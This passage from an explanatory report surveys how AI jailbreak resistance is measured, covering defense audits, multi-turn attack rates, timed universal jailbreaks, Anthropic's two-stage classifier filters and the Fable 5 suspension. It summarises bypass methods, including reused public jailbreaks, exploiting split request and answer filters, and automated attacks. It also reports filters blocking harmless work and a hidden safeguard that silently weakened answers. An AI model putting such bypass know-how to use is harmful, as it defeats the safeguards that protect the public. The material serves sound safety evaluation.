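| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the request seven times and takes a vote | Rewording breaks them | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | They look statistically odd | 11.5% |

None of these gave consistent protection. The first two have formal guarantees designed for a particular attack, which adds a string of odd-looking, often computer-generated text to a harmful request. If the added string is no longer than a set limit, one of Erase-and-Check's deletions removes exactly that string and leaves the bare harmful request, so the method detects the attack at least as often as its underlying filter detects bare requests. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if changing a small number of characters makes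 the attack fail.

The prompts in the audit were fluent requests whose harmful aim lay in the meaning of the whole text. They had no added string to delete, and a few typing errors don't change what a paragraph means. The guarantees are still mathematically correct, but they don't cover such requests. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted.

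The other three defenses came with no proofs about jailbreaks. Two of them reword a request while trying to preserve its meaning, so they also preserve a harmful meaning. The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records. Its designers had warned that it was not suited to prompts written by people.

Pratap and colleagues also report that defenses sometimes made models less safe. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often than with no defense. Much of this may be noise. The success rate against Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% under perplexity filtering, even though a filter that only blocks requests cannot cause more of them to succeed. The clearest case is Microsoft's Phi-4, where the rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, though a result that strong is less surprising among 30 comparisons. Self-Denoised Smoothing, by contrast, lowered the rate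 for IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%. Still, *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same requests with and without defenses and also found that a defense can turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

The sixth defense was a monitor that checks a conversation after every turn. The published method did not specify how to combine evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues added a standard rule that keeps a running total and raises an alarm when it gets too high. Under a fixed limit on false alarms, this rule minimizes the worst-case delay, provided that the scores tend to rise once an attack begins and fall otherwise. In the test, each turn looked harmless, so the total seldom rose. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful bypass, and the monitor caught 306 of those, or 12%. It also raised a false alarm in 15% of the others.

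These figures may understate how well conversation monitors work in general. Half of the records came from a version that scored turns by keywords, which is bound to miss politely worded requests, and Pratap and colleagues did not report the two versions separately. They also did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so the audit cannot show how much the monitor prevented.

For single requests, the model mattered more than the defense. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defense, but this did not carry over to conversations. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, gave harmful help in 76% of the monitored conversations, compared with 5% for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1. Pratap and colleagues think the models most at risk are those that learned to refuse only single messages. Wei and colleagues described this gap in refusal training in 2023.

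## How robustness is measured, and how deployed models have done

Testers usually measure how well a model resists misuse by its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that obtain the prohibited help. The rate depends as much on the attempts as on the model, so results for the same model can differ widely. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, ran published jailbreak tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resistance. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the same model for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and report in *Security Stress Test* that they got harmful help in 98% to 100% of attempts in every subject they tried.

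### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Ubicloud used fixed sets of prompts that other researchers had written and published. A developer can train a model to refuse these prompts, or others like them, without making it better at resisting new ones, as apparently happened with the early version of Claude that Wei and colleagues tested. Even if nobody trains on the test, fixed prompts don't measure how well a model resists a person who tries something else after a refusal. Fixed sets also become too easy. Three of the four models in Ubicloud's comparison scored 99.5 or more on jailbreaks, which makes it hard to tell which of them has the best defense.

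Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on this particular model. When they simply asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, it refused every time. They then tried three methods, which they estimate take an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked every time without changes. The researchers sent their requests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still block this method.

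A fixed set can also make a model look worse than it is, if it consists of prompts chosen because they had already succeeded against that model. OpenAI built such a set by having other AI models attack its earlier products. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's figure is a poor guide to how it handles other requests. With its filters running, Sol refused about two-thirds of SecureBio's requests. Astra's figure could be too high, because OpenAI had trained Astra against some of the same attackers. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training. Even if all of Astra's failures were on that half, it refused about 95% of those prompts, so the improvement isn't just memorization.

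Some testers let the attacker respond to what the model writes. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared this kind of test with the ordinary kind on 15 closed models for the network company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. They also made 6,986 attacks across all the models in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these results for six of the models:

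| Model | Attacks that succeeded with one message | Attacks that succeeded over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite looks about as weak as Grok on single messages, but it had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in longer conversations. Extra turns can't by themselves make attacks less successful, because an attacker can always stop after the first. The two tests must also have differed in something else, such as what the attackers asked for or how skilfully they asked. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, but it does support Conley and Chang's main point that a good score on single messages doesn't guarantee a good score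 in conversation.

Grok's rate over several turns fell by about 45 percentage points when reasoning was switched on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering. Someone using an app built on Grok may not know which setting its developer chose.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that surround them in finished products. Their requests covered everything from security to profanity, so some of the successes may have produced only rude text. According to Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns in July 2026. That information could be anything from encyclopedia material to working instructions, and the number of turns doesn't show which. The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, but this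 is probably not a result on biology, because it matches Grok's rate on all subjects in the May study.

### Whether the answer is any use

Since a large test produces thousands of answers, testers often have another AI model grade them. The simplest grader checks only whether the tested model refused, so it counts a vague or wrong answer as a success. By that standard, the Llama 2 variant that Lin and colleagues tested would have had a success rate of about 90%, although most of its code didn't compile.

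Getting past a safeguard can make a model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named and measured this loss. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy on mathematics fell by as much as 92%.

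Good jailbreaks may avoid most of this loss, so it isn't a dependable safeguard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under the attacks by Struppek and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* jailbreaks whose answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also warns that a high compliance rate may not mean high risk, since it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could understand them.

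When OpenAI judges how serious a jailbreak is, it first checks whether the method gets help that its rules forbid. It now also measures how much worse the model performs while the method is in use. For cybersecurity, it does this by having the jailbroken model attempt a standard set of exploit-writing tasks. Four outside companies tested GPT-6 Astra with more access than ordinary users get, including feedback on which layer of safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which no customer can see.

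A model could also get a perfect score on resistance by refusing everything. To penalize this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. OpenAI thinks some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, may come from refusing too much in general.

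### Trying again and again

A low success rate per attempt is not much comfort if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A model that blocks 99% of attempts is still more likely than not to give harmful help to someone who spends an afternoon trying. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers accounts for this by allowing the attacker n attempts and passing the model only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

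A provider can change these odds by banning users who keep trying. Suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of a ban. An attempt then has three possible results: success (1%), a ban (9.9%, which is 10% of the 99% that fail), or a failure after which the user can carry on (89.1%). Only a success or a ban ends the contest, so the chance that success comes first is

1% ÷ (1% + 9.9%) ≈ 9%

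The ban reduces the user's chance of success from 63% to 9%, even though the safeguard blocks no more attempts than before. Planning to make more than 100 attempts gains the user nothing, because the account lasts only about nine attempts on average.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that one success is enough, that the user has only one account, and that the provider bans people only after failures. Real attackers often do better because they learn from refusals and can get new accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success is back up to about 62%. A ban therefore works only as well as the provider can recognize returning users or make new accounts hard to get, and the black market in stolen credentials that Google describes makes both more difficult. But attempts can be less independent than the calculation assumes. If a model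 refuses a trick because its developer trained it to, 100 slight variations may all fail for the same reason. Nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model, so the first calculation applies there.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from finding no jailbreak. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, since 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. As in the example above, a 1% rate means that at least one of 100 attempts will probably succeed. Testers who report that they found no jailbreak should therefore also report how extensively they searched. OpenAI reports that one part of its own searches used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single high-end chip, not counting the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks.

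### Universal jailbreaks and the hours they take

A narrow jailbreak works for one harmful request or a few similar ones, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests without the user having to redesign it each time. A narrow jailbreak is enough for somebody who wants one offensive joke, but a person trying to make a weapon would have many questions, including some that come up only when an experiment goes wrong. Without a universal jailbreak, that person would have to find a new narrow one for each question. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information.

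Evaluators have no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by FAR.AI, requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute looks for methods that work reliably across a range of requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. A jailbreak could easily meet FAR.AI's standard but not the institute's.

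The institute mainly measures robustness by how long its experts take to find the first universal jailbreak. Reusing a jailbreak takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in finding it. The experts pose as attackers and work with leading developers, who can then fix the weaknesses they find. Between November 2023 and December 2025, the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems, though it did not test the safeguards of all of them. It found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

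An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, this took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The first attack only required finding and applying a public method, whereas the second required inventing a new one, so the comparison leaves out the time somebody else had spent inventing the first method. The later model was still harder to attack in practice, because known methods no longer worked and a novice would probably need much longer than seven hours to develop a new one.

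These are also only two models, and the institute doesn't name them. Other comparisons suggest that the second was not typical of the models available at the time. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. On biology alone, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

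The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses. Some filters cover only one subject, and biology has received the most attention. Biology may also be easier to protect than cybersecurity, since fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Making models more capable doesn't seem to be enough to make them robust. In data from a public competition to attack AI models, differences in scores on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. This fits the conflict between training goals that Wei and colleagues described.

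Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are, what they already know and what tools they have. The UK AI Security Institute's team had six more months of practice when it tested the second model, so the 40-fold difference may understate the improvement. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, hours of human work will become a worse measure of the resources an attack requires.

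The institute timed another test, on cybersecurity, in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

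As of late October 2026, the institute's blog lists no timed safeguard test of a newer named model. The institute tested OpenAI's newer models for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but with their cyber safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do. Those results therefore do not measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

FAR.AI's leaderboard from July 2026 covers somewhat newer models, and it measures effort in money instead of hours. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into their parts and built software that recombined them automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions, and calculated what an attacker using this software would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak:

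| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 (none found) |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is probably too large to be an accident of the method. FAR.AI notes that defenses exist for every weakness it found, and that other companies already use them. But the higher figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because they measure the cost of finding a jailbreak by recombining known tricks, and a skilled attacker could find a new one for less. Even $14,000 is not much for a government or a successful criminal group. FAR.AI also deliberately left some types of attack out of the test, and says that passing it does not certify a model as secure.

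### Why the results do not add up to one ranking

It is tempting to put all these figures into one list and conclude, for example, that Grok 4.1 Fast (88%) resists misuse better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (98% to 100%). But the tests differed in nearly everything that affects the result:

| Test | What the testers attacked | What they asked for | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Companies' systems with safeguards | Mainly biological misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
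| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Four models with safeguards | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| Struppek and colleagues | One model on its maker's service | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | Success rate of three chosen attacks |
| Conley and Chang | Models without product filters | Many subjects, including profanity | Success rate of many attacks |
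| OpenAI, fixed set | Its own models without filters | Biology, violence and cybersecurity | Share of known attacks refused |

Struppek and colleagues report the success of three methods they selected or developed for DeepSeek's model, while Conley and Chang report an average over many methods, including poor ones. Such an average can be low even if one method works every time, and an attacker needs only that one. Grok might have done as badly as DeepSeek if somebody had looked for the best attack on it.

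Comparisons between models are more reliable within a single test, where every model faces the same attackers and graders, but even then some models may be tested with filters and others without. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where filters may be running, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user would face in each case. But if a closed model scores higher, readers can't tell from the score whether better refusal training or a filter was responsible. A company choosing an open-weight model to run behind its own filters would need to know that.

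### Image generators

Testing an image generator is simpler in one respect. If it produces a sexual picture of a real person, the picture itself is the harm, so testers don't need to check whether it is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

Several bypasses of image safeguards came to light in 2026. In May, researchers told OpenAI about a prompt that made ChatGPT generate images it should have blocked, and got only an automated reply. According to a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline, they believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained sexual and violent pictures from Grok with a jailbreak that had also worked on ChatGPT. The prompt never openly asked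 for such content, so a filter that checked only the request would have had little to detect, though a check on the finished picture should still have caught it.

The problem extended to newer products and other companies. In October 2026, researchers got nude images from recent OpenAI and Google image generators, using a method that reportedly worked fairly consistently. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report, gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the finding can't be compared with the chatbot tests. Neither company had said at that point what it would change.

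## Filters built to resist determined users, and what they cost ordinary users

Claude Fable 5 is one of the two models for which FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak. Its filters follow a design Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, which is meant to withstand people who keep trying to bypass it. The design is unusually well documented because Anthropic has published two generations of it, along with their test results, costs and error rates.

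Both generations were built to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Somebody making such a weapon would have many questions, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, point out that an untrained person could not tell which answers were wrong. A filter can therefore be useful even if it sometimes lets an answer through. In a simplified calculation, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all of ten steps would be

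0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also ignores textbooks, experts and other AI models, any of which might fill a gap.

### Written rules, and examples made from them

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Anthropic had language models write most of the examples for its filter. The company's researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. The rules about permitted content keep the filter from blocking a whole subject.

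A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for every category in the rules. Other software translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks. The researchers added harmless requests from contractors. To make the filter cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

They used the examples to train two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

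The system can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. Training on that number from the start is unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed the training score gradually:

score at token t = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

They started with ω at 0, so that every token counted, and raised it to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

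### Two versions, tested in different ways

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all of them. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent at least 3,000 hours on it, and probably closer to 4,700.

No method got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but only because a programming error let the answer continue briefly after the filter had flagged it. The filter did let some harmful information through, and the most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to six of the ten questions.

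The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and many more rules about harmless content. The low costs it reports belong to this second version, which the 3,000 hours of attacks did not test:

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
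| Attackers | About 183 people | About 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate of 4.4%, compared with 86% without the filters |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |
| Added computing | High | 23.7% |

The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The false-positive rate also depends on which subjects the filter covers. It was about 1.74% when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules.

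They also measured how much each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. These prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the request filter reduced it to 2%, and then adding the answer filter reduced it to 0.5%.

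In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got an answer to at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

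Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally have repaired them. But real attackers don't have to finish in a week.

### The 2026 version, step by step

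The first design had one filter for the request and another for the answer, so neither filter could recognize harm that was clear only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this, though doing so often made the model perform worse. One bypass cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%. Another cut it only to 49%, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

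They first replaced the separate request and answer filters with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It was harder to bypass but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they split the work into two stages.

The first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that runs on every exchange. It uses the activations the model produces anyway as it writes, multiplies each one by a learned weight, and adds the results to get a total, z. It then converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

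p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A probe requires almost no extra computing. For one of Google's open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the probe's score there and τ is a constant. Tokens with low scores hardly count, while a high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

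If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a stronger classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both read text make more similar mistakes.

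An alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so many false alarms are acceptable. Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second check cleared about 99% of what it received.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with the versions that led up to it, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

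| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in added computing that Anthropic reports is relative to the compute-heavy system in the second row. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

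That article also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of the drop can't be due to the two-stage design, because the rebuilt 2025 system already refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

### What the 1,700 hours found, and what they could not rule out

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to bypass the final system. They found one serious bypass, meaning one that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none that worked on all eight.

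One bypass is too few to show how much better the new system is. At the rebuilt 2025 system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average. If bypasses occur independently, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The result suggests that the new system is harder to break, but luck or a less skilful group of testers could also explain it.

Its immediate predecessor, the two-stage system without a probe, did have universal jailbreaks, which expert testers outside the paid program found with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifiers are, as the programming error in the 2025 test showed.

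*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the automated attack AISI announced in February 2026 worked against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's request filter for GPT-5. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both developed specific defenses against the attack. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, and recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. It notes that repeated blocks on an ordinary account would probably lead to a ban.

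Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to look for such patterns. This reduces users' privacy somewhat. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a successor model, responds to customers' complaints about this rule by promising a system in which business customers store the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any retention.

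### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's two-stage scan first checks only whether a message touches on a subject such as biology, while Anthropic's probe checks for harm from the start. A student's homework question about cells should therefore trigger OpenAI's first stage but not Anthropic's probe, although neither system ought to block it.

The two companies also publish different kinds of figures. Anthropic gives the share of real traffic its filters refuse and the hours testers spent attacking them. OpenAI has published SecureBio's test results, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests. The gap between that rate and Anthropic's 0.05% means little, because SecureBio's requests were written for a biology test, while most of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with weapons or biology. Comparing the filters would require running both on the same requests.

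Google seems to have published no comparable figures for Gemini's filters. Its threat reports describe misuse it found and accounts it closed, but they don't show how many harmful requests the filters miss or how many harmless ones they block.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

The earlier example of a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests showed that most blocks can be mistakes when harm is rare. This probably still holds at a refusal rate as low as 0.05%. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, that the filter catches 95% of them, and that it also blocks 500 harmless ones. It then blocks 9.5 harmful exchanges on average, and the share of blocks that are correct is

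9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

The number of harmful exchanges is invented, and the true figure isn't public. The other two numbers are close to Anthropic's published results, although those results come from different versions of the system. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about 10 harmless exchanges in a million, one-fiftieth as many as in the example.

A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm. Several blocks on one account are weaker evidence than they would be if mistakes fell on users at random. A virologist may trigger a biology filter all day, while someone who uses the same model to write advertisements never does. This makes bans riskier for the people whose work looks most like misuse, and the average refusal rate doesn't show the difference between users.

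Whether stopping 9.5 harmful exchanges justifies 500 mistaken blocks depends on how much each mistake disrupts the user. The disruption may be small if a slightly weaker model answers instead. It is larger if the block interrupts hours of automated work, or if the weaker model can't do the job.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more mistakes when it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's cybersecurity filter uses the same two stages, a probe followed by a stronger classifier. Anthropic trained the filter mainly on long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because it expects large-scale misuse to take that form. In one test, where Fable 5 tried to write exploits with no attempt to disguise the task, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns.

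As a safety margin, the filter also blocks the probably harmless requests mentioned earlier. For example, a filter might score requests from 0 to 100, with clearly harmful ones scoring at least 80. If it blocks everything above 75, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 10 points may get it through. Blocking everything above 50 would stop the same disguised request, because it still scores at least 70.

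But the second filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 75, so the provider accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. Anthropic adds that many bypasses get an attacker only into the margin, where answers are unlikely to be dangerous.

The launch figure for Fable 5 was interventions in under 5% of sessions. This is not directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover many more subjects. For example, they blocked nearly all questions about biology. Anthropic said that narrower filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

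Users complained almost at once. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports that the filters blocked harmless messages and edits to a security specialist's résumé. The headline is misleading because the 5% covers interventions of every kind. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and quotes a joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. We can't tell from such reports how often the filters made these mistakes.

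Before ending the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging.

### Safeguards that users could not see

One set of Fable 5's safeguards drew complaints for a different reason: it made the model less effective at helping users build advanced language models, without telling them. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up this work at other companies, which might not protect their models as well. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the original system card, which estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

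Anthropic reversed its decision to hide these safeguards two days after the launch, and it now openly sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Its original reason for hiding them, which Willison (2026) reproduced, was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests and cause very few false positives.

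This argument has some merit. Immediate feedback was one of the things that helped participants in the 2025 public challenge, and hiding a safeguard removes that feedback. By the same reasoning, making the safeguards visible probably increased the number of harmless requests they catch.

But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive worse. Users who see a block can reword the request, use another model or complain, while those who get a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and build on it. The company also loses complaints that would help it find the filter's mistakes. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

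### Narrowing the blocks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 redirects to a weaker model. Its staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They then generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier.

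People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because harmless and harmful research in these fields overlap too much for better rules to separate them. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Fable 5 therefore remains of little use for professional biology research and drug development unless Anthropic knows who is asking, and the company has set up an access program for vetted life scientists.

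The 85% describes how often the filter intervenes, so it doesn't show whether the new version misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. If the retrained classifier is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, it could block far fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, though Anthropic gave up some of the safety margin if it mainly moved the threshold.

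In September Anthropic made a similar change to the cybersecurity filters. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this drop comes from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5's filters blocked. Fable 5.1 still may not write exploits for those flaws. The change helps programmers check their own code for weaknesses, but it also helps attackers find weaknesses to exploit.

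## How serious a bypass is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The restriction on looking for software flaws, which Anthropic later relaxed with Fable 5.1, was at the center of a dispute in June 2026. Researchers found a way around it on Fable 5, and the US government responded with an order that took the model offline for nearly three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no accepted way to measure severity.

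### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, got the model to identify flaws in software. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone about the finding. It is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access to the model.

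On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Under these controls, giving the technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

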